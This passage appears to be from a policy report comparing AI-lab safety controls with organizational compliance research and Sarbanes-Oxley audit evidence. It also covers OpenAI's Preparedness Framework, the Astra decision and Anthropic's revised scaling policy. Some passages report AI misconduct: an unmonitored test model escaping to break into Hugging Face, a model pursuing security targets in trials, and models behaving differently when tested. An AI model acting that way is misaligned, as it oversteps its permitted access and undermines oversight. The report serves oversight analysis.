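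OpenAI's failure to monitor its cyberattack tests may have begun in this second way, since the company built its monitors for work it considered riskier. But if the two employees who emailed top executives described the exchange accurately, OpenAI later chose to leave the gap open. Outside pressure may also make decoupling more likely. Bromley and colleagues cite a study of stock exchanges around the world, by Weber and colleagues, which found that decoupling was more likely when countries had set up their exchanges under coercion. This suggests that controls labs adopt mainly to satisfy the White House may be more prone to decoupling too.

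*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes activities whose main purpose is managing safety ("safety work") from the prevention of injury ("the safety of work"). Because prevention is extremely hard to measure, organizations treat evidence that they have done safety work as evidence that the work is safe. They come to count a risk as reduced, for example, because a risk assessment is on file. But Rae and Provan think some safety work is necessary even when it prevents nothing, because a company couldn't keep operating without convincing outsiders that it was doing enough for safety.

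*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) divides safety work into four kinds: affirming that safety matters, proving it to outsiders, setting and following rules, and physically changing the workplace. The study found that safety professionals concentrated on the first three. Changing the workplace was harder because line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. Safety professionals often could not say what a particular task was meant to achieve. At an AI lab, the equivalent of changing the workplace would be properly sealing a test environment, rather than writing a policy that requires it.

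*smoke screen safety*, a post on a safety blog, objects that the fourfold scheme leaves out what safety is really about, which is helping people tackle risk. This seems partly right, since a colleague who talks an engineer through a dangerous job is improving safety, but that help does not fit neatly under any of the four headings.

### Rules that help people do the work

Paul Adler and Bryan Borys (1996) pointed out in *Two Types of Bureaucracy* that employees often don't see formal rules as a burden kept for the sake of appearances, which is how the research so far makes them look. Some studies had found that formal rules left staff alienated and dissatisfied, while others found that they reduced confusion and stress. Adler and Borys suggested that the studies had mixed up coercive rules, which are meant to make reluctant people obey, with enabling rules, which record the best known way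 of doing a task so that people can do it well without working it out again.

The idea of an enabling procedure comes from the design of machines. A designer who distrusts the operators hides the mechanism and locks the settings, while one who trusts them makes the machine easy to understand and repair. Similarly, people who use an enabling procedure know the reason for each step and how their task fits into the wider process. They can fix the procedure when it breaks down and may depart from it when circumstances call for it. Checklists for pilots and surgeons are probably the best-known attempts at rules of this kind.

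Adler had earlier studied a car plant in Fremont, California, which General Motors had closed and reopened as a joint venture with Toyota. Before the closure, industrial engineers had set the standard for each job. After it reopened, teams of workers timed the jobs and wrote the standards themselves. The work was at least as regimented as before, but productivity and quality rose sharply, even though most of the first workers had worked at the old plant. Toyota had also changed the management and offered much greater job security, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from having workers write the standards.

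This account applies to part of what went wrong at OpenAI, where one team's observations never reached the leaders who needed them in July. A procedure that showed responders what other teams had reported would have made their job easier, and they would have had little reason to evade it.

Adler and Borys's enabling rules help less with the executives who, according to the two employees, put the release schedule first. Such rules work best when the people who follow them want roughly what the rules are for. An executive under pressure to release a model may not, and could use the freedom to depart from a rule when circumstances call for it as a loophole. So a lab may need rules that help its engineers and bind its executives. If Silbey is right that safety programmes tend to place responsibility on the people with the least authority, labs will be tempted to bind their engineers and give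 their executives discretion instead.

In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik found that a policy adopted for show can also end up changing the work. Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal, analytical budgeting system under outside pressure. Its leaders disliked the system and went on allocating money much as before. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people who understood the system, and many of them believed in it. As they grew in number and influence, the agency began to use the system to set its budgets.

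This is a case study of one agency, so it shows that the change can happen but not how often. It also suggests that the change depends on staff, since the agency hired believers, who stayed and gained influence. OpenAI, by contrast, lost many of its safety staff in 2024. If turning paper commitments into practice depends on people like them, a lab that keeps its safety policies but loses its safety staff becomes less likely to follow those policies.

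### Whether paperwork competes with safety work

The two accounts disagree mainly about how people's other work changes when an organization starts to reward documentation. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect whatever the tests don't cover. A simplified version of their model fits safety work well.

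Suppose an engineer puts effort e1 into documented safety, such as test reports and sign-offs, and effort e2 into undocumented safety, such as chasing an odd result or wondering what the tests have missed. The rewards for each unit of effort are b1 and b2. The reward for undocumented work may be little more than a clear conscience and the respect of colleagues. The cost of the effort to the engineer is

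½(e1² + e2²) + k·e1·e2

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is harder than the last. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the two tasks affect each other. If k is positive, the tasks compete, because time spent on forms leaves the engineer with less energy for anything else. If k is negative, each task makes the other easier, as when an engineer writing up a test notices something strange in the results.

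The engineer chooses the efforts that make total reward minus cost as large as possible. At that point, a little more of either effort would add as much cost as reward, so b1 = e1 + k·e2 and b2 = e2 + k·e1. Solving these two equations gives

e1 = (b1 − k·b2)/(1 − k²) and e2 = (b2 − k·b1)/(1 − k²)

Now suppose that b2 is 1 and the company, after a scandal, raises b1 from 1 to 1.5.

| | Documented effort (e1) | Undocumented effort (e2) |
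| --- | --- | --- |
| The tasks compete (k = 0.5) | rises from 0.67 to 1.33 | falls from 0.67 to 0.33 |
| The tasks are independent (k = 0) | rises from 1 to 1.5 | stays at 1 |
| The tasks support each other (k = −0.5) | rises from 2 to 2.67 | rises from 2 to 2.33 |

Documented effort rises in every row, so an increase in paperwork is not evidence of how the other quantities changed. When the tasks compete, documented effort doubles and undocumented effort halves, but an auditor would see only the doubling. Critics who say that paperwork drives out real safety work are claiming that k is positive. Adler and Borys's enabling rules are, roughly, rules that make k negative.

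Formal controls can still make a company safer when k is positive, because documented work can also prevent harm. If k is 0.5, the engineer gives up half a unit of undocumented effort for each extra unit of documented effort. The company is safer overall if a unit of documented effort prevents more than half as much harm as a unit of undocumented effort. So the critics also have to show that the documented work achieves little, which is why means-ends decoupling matters so much to their case.

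The company could also protect undocumented work by rewarding it more. In this example, raising b2 from 1 to 1.25 would keep e2 at 0.67. But it is hard to reward work that leaves no record, so Holmström and Milgrom concluded that it can be better to weaken the incentive for the measurable task or to give the two tasks to different people. A lab might hire documentation staff so that its engineers can keep investigating, but from outside this would look much like the separate audit units that Power took as a sign of decoupling.

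The model leaves out a good deal:

- It has no third task for getting the model released on time, which may take effort from both kinds of safety work.
- It treats all documented effort as real, although people can fill in a form without doing the check.
- It has no managers who read the reports, feel reassured and take bigger risks.
- It holds b2 fixed, but engineers who feel distrusted may come to care less about work that nobody sees.
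- It holds k and the staff fixed, while Adler and Borys would redesign the rule and Tilcsik's agency changed because it hired new people.

No public estimate of k exists for any AI lab. The value of k probably differs from one control to another, so "more paperwork" may be too broad a category to support or oppose.

### Signs that separate the two accounts

Even without measuring k, people with access to a lab could look for signs of which account fits a particular control.

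| What to look at | If the control is symbolic | If it supports the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What reviews find | Mostly missing signatures and late forms | Also faults in the tests and systems themselves |
| Why the procedure changes | Audits, new laws and bad publicity | Often, suggestions from the people who use it |
| Checks that nobody requires | Staff do fewer of them | Staff do as many as before, or more |
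| Requests for exceptions | Managers grant nearly all of them, or nobody records them | Managers give reasons and refuse some |
| The people who run it | They have little say over the work | They gain influence over it |

The number of checks that nobody requires is the most direct evidence about k. A lab could introduce a new documentation rule in some teams a few months before others and count the unplanned investigations each team opens in the meantime. It shouldn't reward teams for the count, or they would soon open investigations as a formality.

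These signs are more useful for finding neglected rules than for finding useless rules that everybody follows. To find the useless ones, a lab needs to test whether its controls would catch a real problem. It could put a model with a known dangerous behaviour through its standard tests without telling the testers, or stage a severe alert and see whether the people on call stop the run. The procedure is at fault if staff follow it perfectly and the problem still goes uncaught.

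The companies hold most of this evidence, and outsiders tend to see the safety department's output instead. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, Provan and Rae (2020) raised this problem with Australian workplace inspectors, asking what evidence the inspectors relied on when they tried to influence frontline work indirectly. The Accord's auditors will have the same difficulty getting evidence unless they can watch tests, talk to engineers and stage some of the alerts themselves.

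## Signed statements and internal-control audits under Sarbanes-Oxley

Accountants have worked for more than twenty years on how an outsider can judge a company's checks on itself, a problem the White House Accord's auditors now face. Thousands of companies had to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 in full, while many small ones could put off or skip part of the work, so researchers have been able to compare the two groups. Few other controls adopted after a scandal have been studied as much. The evidence suggests that the Act changed how companies and auditors work, but it is much less clear that it made accounts more accurate.

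### What Enron and WorldCom exposed

Enron, an energy trader, hid debts and inflated its profits through partnerships that its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran and profited from. The company's code of conduct forbade this conflict of interest, but the board waived the code for him. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned slightly more from selling Enron other services than from auditing it, so a strict audit could have cost Andersen far more than the audit fee.

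The fraud at WorldCom, a telephone company, was simpler. WorldCom paid other companies to carry its calls, and its finance staff recorded about $3.8 billion of those costs as investments in equipment. An ordinary cost reduces profit at once, while an investment reduces it gradually over years, so WorldCom looked far more profitable than it was. Andersen audited WorldCom too and missed the fraud. WorldCom's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, began finding the entries in 2002. The finance chief then asked Cooper to postpone the audit, but her team continued.

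Both companies had formal controls, but senior people set them aside. Auditors also had little to fear from doing a poor job. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) explain in *SOX after Ten Years* that auditors answered only to state licensing bodies and to lightly enforced self-regulation, under a part-time board that audit firms dominated.

### What the Act requires

The main provisions on signatures and internal controls are these:

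- **Section 302.** The chief executive and finance chief sign each annual and quarterly report. They certify that it contains no material misstatement or omission, that they have evaluated the company's controls, and that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses.
- **Section 906.** An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the false certification was wilful.
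- **Section 404(a).** Management assesses the company's internal controls over financial reporting every year and publishes its conclusion.
- **Section 404(b).** The outside auditor gives an opinion on those controls too. Smaller companies are exempt.
- **The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).** This nonprofit corporation sets standards for the auditors of public companies, inspects their work and can discipline them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, appoints its directors.

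None of this specifies which controls a company must have. Coates and Srinivasan point out that a 1977 law already required adequate controls, and that a company may still keep a control its auditor considers weak. Section 404 requires the company to disclose the weakness, and relies on investors and the threat of lawsuits to make the company fix it.

Other parts of the Act changed incentives directly. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it gave control of the auditor's contract to the board's audit committee. According to Coates and Srinivasan, services other than auditing fell from almost 51% of the fees that auditors received from their audit clients in 2002 to about 21% in 2005. (Some of the big firms had begun to spin off their consulting arms before the Act, so it does not deserve all the credit.)

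Researchers know least about the effects of the signatures, because Sections 302 and 906 applied to public companies of every size at about the same time, leaving no exempt group for comparison. A signature makes it harder for an executive to claim ignorance later, but prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. Prosecutors tested the new penalties early on against Richard Scrushy, who had been chief executive of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud.

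### One control from design to disclosure

Suppose a company wants to prevent a fraud like WorldCom's. It requires anyone who moves an operating cost into an asset account to attach documents justifying the entry and to get approval from someone outside the finance department.

The auditor first asks whether the control would work if everyone followed it. Requiring approval for accounting entries would not have stopped WorldCom's fraud if the approver reported to the finance chief, even if every entry had been signed.

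Next, management and the auditor test whether people follow it. Say the company makes several thousand such entries a year and the auditor draws 25 at random. If staff skipped the approval on one entry in ten, the chance that all 25 were approved is about 7%. If they skipped it on one in fifty, the chance rises to about 60%. A random sample could easily miss a few very large false entries, which are closer to what WorldCom had, so auditors also pick out the largest and most unusual entries.

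An auditor who finds missing approvals must decide how serious they are. Ge and McVay (2005) quote the PCAOB's original definition of a material weakness, a flaw that leaves "more than a remote likelihood" that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement. The auditor can report a material weakness without finding an actual error. The decision depends on how large an error could get through and how likely that is, and there is plenty of room to argue about both.

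If management then repairs the control before the end of the financial year, the weakness may never appear in its annual assessment. Otherwise, management has to report that its controls were ineffective, and the auditor issues an adverse opinion on them. The accounts themselves may still be right, because the auditor can check the doubtful entries by hand.

### Whether accounts became more accurate

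The most useful comparisons are between companies just above and just below a size limit. For several years, American companies could put off complying with section 404 if their public float (the value of the shares that outside investors hold) was under $75 million. A company with a float of $80 million should be much like one with a float of $70 million, so if their accounts then start to differ, section 404 is a likely cause.

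In *The effect of SOX section 404*, Iliev (2010) used this limit, focusing on companies with a float between $50 million and $100 million. Section 404 made companies report their earnings more conservatively, which usually means counting income later and losses sooner. But it was costly, and on balance it lowered the market value of small companies. Investors apparently thought the controls cost small companies more than they were worth.

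In a similar study of companies between $25 million and $125 million, summarized by the accounting firm Marcum (2010), Nagy found that compliance made materially misstated accounts less likely. McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited studied the same size range from 2004 to 2015 in *Have the Costs of SOX Section 404(b) Changed Over Time?*. They estimated that compliance with section 404(b) raised audit fees by about 50% and overheads by about 25%, but found no evidence that it led to fewer restatements (corrections of accounts already published) or more reliable earnings figures.

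Part of this disagreement may come from a change in what the small, exempt companies had to do. Until 2007 they could put off both the management assessment and the auditor's opinion required by section 404, so early studies measured the effects of the two together. After that, they had to assess their own controls and were exempt only from the auditor's opinion. Most of the benefit may have come from making managers examine their controls at all, but this is only a guess, because the studies also differ in their methods.

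Comparisons around a size limit have two weaknesses. First, companies can choose which side of the limit they fall on. The economist Dhammika Dharmapala estimated that companies near the limit held their float down by about $1.7 million to avoid section 404(b), which suggests they expected compliance to cost a net $4 million to $6 million over the years. Second, the comparisons provide little evidence about large companies, where the cost matters less and a fraud can do far more damage. Enron was worth hundreds of times as much as the companies in these studies.

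More recent evidence comes from an exemption the SEC introduced in 2020 for small companies with annual revenue below $100 million. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) cites a study that found the newly exempt companies did not report different rates of control weaknesses afterwards and their financial reporting did not get worse. This weakens the case for requiring an auditor's opinion, but not decisively. The companies had recently had their controls audited, and, as the SEC says about its latest proposal, any damage would probably be gradual.

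Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act. They concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved since 2002, but that research on whether the Act caused the improvement was weak. They also concluded that nobody could yet say whether the Act's benefits exceeded its costs. Some improvement was likely even without the Act, because stock exchanges had tightened their own rules at about the same time and Congress passed the Act just after an exceptionally bad run of scandals.

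In a survey of finance executives by SEC staff (2009), 73% said that section 404 had improved their company's internal controls, and 48% said it had improved the company's ability to prevent and detect fraud. Most of those who compared costs with benefits thought the costs were larger. Finance executives have reasons both to complain about compliance and to think well of their own controls, so their answers are only moderately informative. Under the three tests for a control, there is a fairly good case that behaviour changed, but whether harm fell is contested.

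### Warnings that arrive late

An audit of controls should warn investors before the accounts go wrong. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, tested this on companies that later restated their accounts and whose controls were evidently weak when they made the errors. Only 32.4% had disclosed a material weakness in their control reports from that time. The others, along with their auditors, had reported that the controls were effective. The share that disclosed a weakness also fell over time.

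Companies were less likely to report a weakness they had if they were larger, needed outside funding, used one of the biggest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for other services. A frontier lab is likely to have at least the first two traits. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to companies whose weak controls never led to a restatement.

A later study by the same authors and Biyu Wu suggests why companies stay quiet. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes how they followed 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand and 525 had not. The companies that had given a warning fared worse after the restatement:

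| What happened after the restatement | How much likelier if the company had warned investors |
| --- | --- |
| SEC enforcement action | about 6% |
| Class-action lawsuit | 5% to 10% |
| Departure of the chief executive or finance chief | 15% to 26% |
| Change of auditor | 6% to 9% |

The comparison accounts for the size and length of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction. The researchers' explanation is that a company that has disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that it knew nothing. An executive who reads this evidence would learn that it is safer not to look hard for weaknesses. However, companies that disclosed weaknesses might have been worse run in ways the study could not measure, which would make the penalty look larger than it is.

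Reported weaknesses do carry some information about fraud. Donelson, Ege and McInnis, in *Internal Control Weakness and Financial Reporting Fraud*, collected about 14,000 auditors' opinions on the controls of large and midsized companies, of which some 1,500 reported a material weakness. They then looked for lawsuits and government actions over the next three years that exposed a fraud, and found 127. A reported weakness had preceded 36 of them. So about 11% of the opinions were adverse, but these came before 28% of the frauds. (The study's own estimate of the added risk, 80% to 90% above the general rate, is lower than these raw counts imply, presumably because it allows for other differences between companies.)

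An adverse opinion is still weak evidence of fraud at any one company, because only about one in forty preceded an exposed fraud. In three quarters of the 36 cases, the fraud was already under way when the auditor reported the weakness, but the auditor did not find it. The link with fraud came from company-wide problems, such as general incompetence in accounting, rather than flaws in a single account. Chief executives were defendants in 111 of the 127 cases, so the person certifying the accounts was often one of the people the controls most needed to restrain.

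Disclosing a weakness also doesn't guarantee that anyone repairs it. The SEC's 2026 proposal gives the share of companies whose managers reported a material weakness:

| Type of company | Needs an auditor's opinion on controls? | Reported a weakness in an average recent year | Reported one four years in a row, up to 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | Yes | about 5% | about 0.4% |
| Midsized | Usually | about 16% | about 4% |
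| Mostly small | No | about 42% | about 25% |

Small companies have fewer people to divide duties among, so the table is not good evidence that auditors account for the difference. But a quarter of the companies in the bottom row told investors four years in a row that their controls did not work, and carried on. Disclosure is not enough unless someone has the power and the interest to act on it.

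The SEC also found only two cases in its data where managers and auditors disagreed about whether controls were effective. Auditors could still be preventing many weaknesses that don't appear in these figures, because managers learn what the auditor has found before they publish their own conclusion, and some fix the problem before the year ends.

### Inspecting the auditors

The clearest success in this literature is the inspection of auditors. The PCAOB examines the files from some of each audit firm's audits and reports how many audits were deficient. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, compared audit firms with different inspection results and followed each firm as its results changed from year to year. Firms issued more adverse opinions after inspectors found more deficiencies in their control audits.

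DeFond and Lennox's 2015 working paper reports that the extra adverse opinions went to companies that deserved them, which suggests that auditors weren't just criticizing everybody out of nervousness. Audit fees also rose. These findings are good evidence that inspectors can make auditors more candid, but they don't show that the accounts became more accurate.

Auditors respond to inspection much as the hospital staff in São Paulo responded to an observer. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* studied the checks that audit firms run on their own teams. Teams can often predict these checks, and they put extra effort into the audits they expect the firm to pick. Effort returns to its earlier level after a good rating, but after a bad one the team works harder for that client in later years, and the client's accounts improve, provided that the PCAOB has not found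 the firm's inspection programme deficient. So inspections seem to help most when they find fault and when someone credible checks the inspection programme.

Critics say that inspectors find too much fault. NACD, an association of company directors, cites an audit industry group's analysis showing that the PCAOB deemed 1,451 of 4,668 inspected audits deficient between 2009 and 2022, or about 31%. Only 37, less than 1% of those inspected, led to a restatement for a material error. This may mean that inspectors spend too much time on flaws in the files. But a deficient audit is one in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion, and most companies' accounts are sound whether or not anyone checks them properly, so the low number of restatements doesn't show that the audits were adequate.

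### What the controls cost and who should be exempt

In the SEC's 2009 survey, companies that needed an auditor's opinion spent an average of $2.87 million a year on section 404. The average fell to $2.33 million after regulators simplified the rules in 2007 and let auditors concentrate on the riskiest controls. The company's own staff time could account for more than half of the cost. According to the SEC, a more recent study of 98 companies by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 in the year a company lost its exemption, probably in part because of section 404(b).

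In June 2025, a House subcommittee held a hearing on whether these costs were still justified. Cunningham (2025), in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, testified that companies had come to design their controls "for auditability rather than effectiveness", much as Power had predicted about audits in general. Cunningham argued that documenting controls takes auditors' time away from difficult accounting judgements, and wanted Congress to exempt more companies with low revenue. The testimony cites figures from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, showing that only 8% to 26% of control reports that came before a material restatement between 2013 and 2022 had mentioned the relevant problem.

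Those figures, together with Rice and Weber's, are strong evidence that control audits are a poor early warning system. Cunningham's argument from the number of restatements is weaker. Restatements peaked at 1,788 in 2006 and stood at 479 in 2024, and Cunningham infers that the Act has not materially reduced errors. But the peak came soon after auditors began looking harder, as one would expect if they were finding old mistakes. Restatements have fallen by almost three quarters since that peak, while the number of public companies, by Cunningham's figures, has fallen by about two fifths since the Act. Without a comparison group, these totals can't show whether the Act materially reduced errors.

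Supporters of section 404(b) can cite the fraud study. Ege, one of its authors, said in CPA Practice Advisor (2017) that it should persuade legislators "to think extra hard before repealing or curtailing this rule", but noted that the study did not examine costs.

In May 2026, the SEC went much further. It proposed raising the threshold above which companies need an auditor's opinion on their controls to a public float of $2 billion, which would exempt about 1,600 more companies. Based on the Government Accountability Office's median, these companies would together save about $350 million a year in fees. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, cites a Financial Times report that accounting firms are trying to protect slightly more than that amount. The SEC argues that the companies still covered would make up about 93.5% of the market by public float.

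The law firm Cleary explains that the proposal would also exempt every newly public company for its first five years, whatever its size. This exemption matters more for AI labs. Google, Meta and Nvidia have been public too long to benefit, but a frontier lab that went public could, even if it were worth more than $1 trillion. The law professor George Georgiev (2026) objects that the rule would also exempt established businesses that have recently separated from a parent company. His example is GE Vernova, which has about 75,000 employees and a public float of $144 billion, and already has its controls audited.

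The New York Stock Exchange also wants to relax its rules. Cohn (2026), in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*, reports that the exchange would give newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit department, which the Institute of Internal Auditors opposes. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the PCAOB has proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. American regulators are therefore proposing to give large, newly listed companies years to arrange the kinds of checks on their accounts that the White House has asked AI labs to start on within weeks.

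Exempting small companies seems reasonable, since they pay the most relative to their size and the studies most relevant to them disagree about the benefit. This reasoning does not apply to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because an extra $2 million a year is trivial to them and their investors have far more to lose.

### What carries over to AI safety

Financial auditors have agreed accounting standards, so they can say what a correct set of accounts would look like and roughly how large an error has to be before it matters. AI auditors have no comparable standard for how a model should behave, or for how likely a dangerous action has to be before a control counts as weak. They can check whether a lab follows its own rules, but this does not show whether the rules are good enough, which is the problem of means-ends decoupling again.

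Financial errors also tend to surface, for example when cash runs out or a new finance chief asks questions, and the company then restates its accounts. Without such restatements, Rice and Weber could not have shown that most control reports had missed the underlying problems. The nearest equivalent at an AI lab is an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, after which people could ask who had known that nobody was monitoring the tests. But a model's hidden flaws don't come to light on a regular schedule. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and some kinds of harm can't be corrected afterward.

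A control opinion describes a company's controls on the last day of its financial year. At OpenAI, about six weeks passed between the first warning sign and the attack on Hugging Face, so an annual opinion could have been out of date before anyone read it. The Accord also has only six companies, so researchers won't be able to compare hundreds of labs above and below a size limit. Evidence about AI controls will have to come from staged tests and close study of individual failures.

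Several lessons from Sarbanes-Oxley probably apply to AI labs. A lab that reports weaknesses in its own safeguards should not fare worse than one that stays silent, or labs will learn to stop looking. If regulators and investors punish every admission, the Accord's auditors may soon report that everything is effective. Auditors should not depend on selling other services to the labs they audit. Somebody also needs to inspect the auditors' work, ideally without telling them in advance which files will be checked. There is better evidence for these inspections than for control audits themselves, so their omission from the Accord seems serious.

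Signed statements could be useful too, if they cover facts an executive can check. No one can honestly certify that a frontier model is safe, but an executive could certify that staff monitored every test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that the board was told about every serious weakness employees reported. If the two OpenAI employees described their emails accurately, the executives who received them would have struggled to sign such a statement before the July incident.

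## Published safety frameworks at AI labs

AI labs mostly write their own safety standards, which they publish as safety frameworks. In American accounting, by contrast, an independent board writes the standards that companies' auditors apply. The idea of these frameworks dates from 2023, and twelve companies had published one when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared them.

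These frameworks can change decisions, as OpenAI's did in August 2026. But a lab can rewrite its framework when it becomes burdensome to follow, and laws that require labs to keep their commitments may encourage them to commit to less.

### How a framework works

A safety framework names a dangerous capability, a test for it, a threshold, the safeguards a model needs once it crosses the threshold, and the person who decides. The table shows these parts of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) for one capability, skill at cyberattacks.

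| Part | OpenAI's rule for cyberattacks |
| --- | --- |
| Capability | Cybersecurity is one of three areas OpenAI tracks, alongside biological and chemical weapons and AI that improves itself. |
| Test | Every covered model takes automated tests before release. Experts investigate further if an internal advisory group asks. |
| Threshold | A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. |
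| Safeguard | Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development". |
| Decision | The advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board can reverse the decision. |

OpenAI's High level, below Critical, covers models that make existing kinds of attack much easier to carry out at scale. A High model needs strong safeguards before release and security controls during development. For a Critical model, OpenAI must also sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm during development. Severe harm means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

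The advisory group has limited power. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members and its chair, and they can make decisions without it.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It was right to act before it was sure, because a rule that required proof first would let development continue during the most uncertain weeks.

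OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously undisclosed flaws. On September 1, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model.

In the same announcement, 25 days after its first warning, it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It had already restarted its large training run on August 28, and released Astra in early September.

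It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework called for a halt until the company had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI stopped much of its work, including its largest planned training run, but continued some training and testing of Astra under the new controls. It may have considered those controls to be the Critical safeguards it had yet to specify. However, the published framework details safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical.

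OpenAI did not finish that update before it released Astra. It said on August 18 that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was under way. On September 28, after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described the company as "working on a framework" for its new training practices. OpenAI therefore decided that its first Critical model was safe enough before it had updated the framework to define "safe enough" at that level.

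OpenAI published some of its evidence. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, without the safeguards in its public version, went after those targets in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve in the first test, which left OpenAI relying on its other safeguards to stop those requests. OpenAI did not say in its announcement what failure rate would have been too high.

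The framework probably deserves some credit for the delay. Astra played no part in the Hugging Face incident, so without a rule about capability, OpenAI would have had less reason to single it out. But the framework did little to prevent that incident, partly because its strictest rules for development applied only to Critical models. A threshold also gives little protection if the company misjudges which models are near it. According to The Next Web, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had left the escaped model unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do.

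The reported breakup of OpenAI's catastrophic-risk team is also disputed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company denies disbanding the team and says it still exists.

### Scoring the documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, compares all twelve companies' frameworks. It scores each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which are based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist, and a firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed them.

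Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The scores rate the documents against what the researchers call an aspirational benchmark, so 18% does not mean that a typical lab does 18% of what it should. A company that matched the highest-scoring framework on each criterion would score 54%, which is a more useful figure because at least one lab has already promised each of those things.

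The gap between the typical framework and the best available practice was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and the best combination of practices scored 75%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. No company scored above 10% on looking for unidentified kinds of danger. The governance gap is harder to excuse than the low scores on unidentified dangers, because other industries worked out how to run internal audits long ago, while nobody has a well-tested way to look for unknown dangers in AI.

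The researchers acknowledge that their scores can't show whether a lab does more or less than it publishes. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. The scores also reflect whether a company has made a promise, even if it promises a threshold too high to catch anything. A typical company could triple its score by copying its competitors' best paragraphs, without running any more tests.

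The ranking also depends on what researchers count. In this study, Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, at 21% and 20%. In an earlier scorecard, AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta only 5%, because that scorecard also covered safety practices beyond the companies' frameworks. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

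Anthropic's top score was for a policy it has since replaced. The old version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required matching safeguards for any model that reached a certain level of capability, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide them. Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that promise. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks labs' safety policies.

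Anthropic staff have given two reasons for revising its safety policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company to conclude that its models were not capable enough to be dangerous. If a test found a dangerous capability, the company might have to stop while its competitors carried on. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Chief scientist Jared Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

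Gallagher sees the change as the predictable result of letting companies write their own rules. In 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht warned that labs would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate promises that held back returns. Gallagher mostly agrees with Kaplan about the cause, since he too says the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. But Gallagher concludes that all labs need binding external standards.

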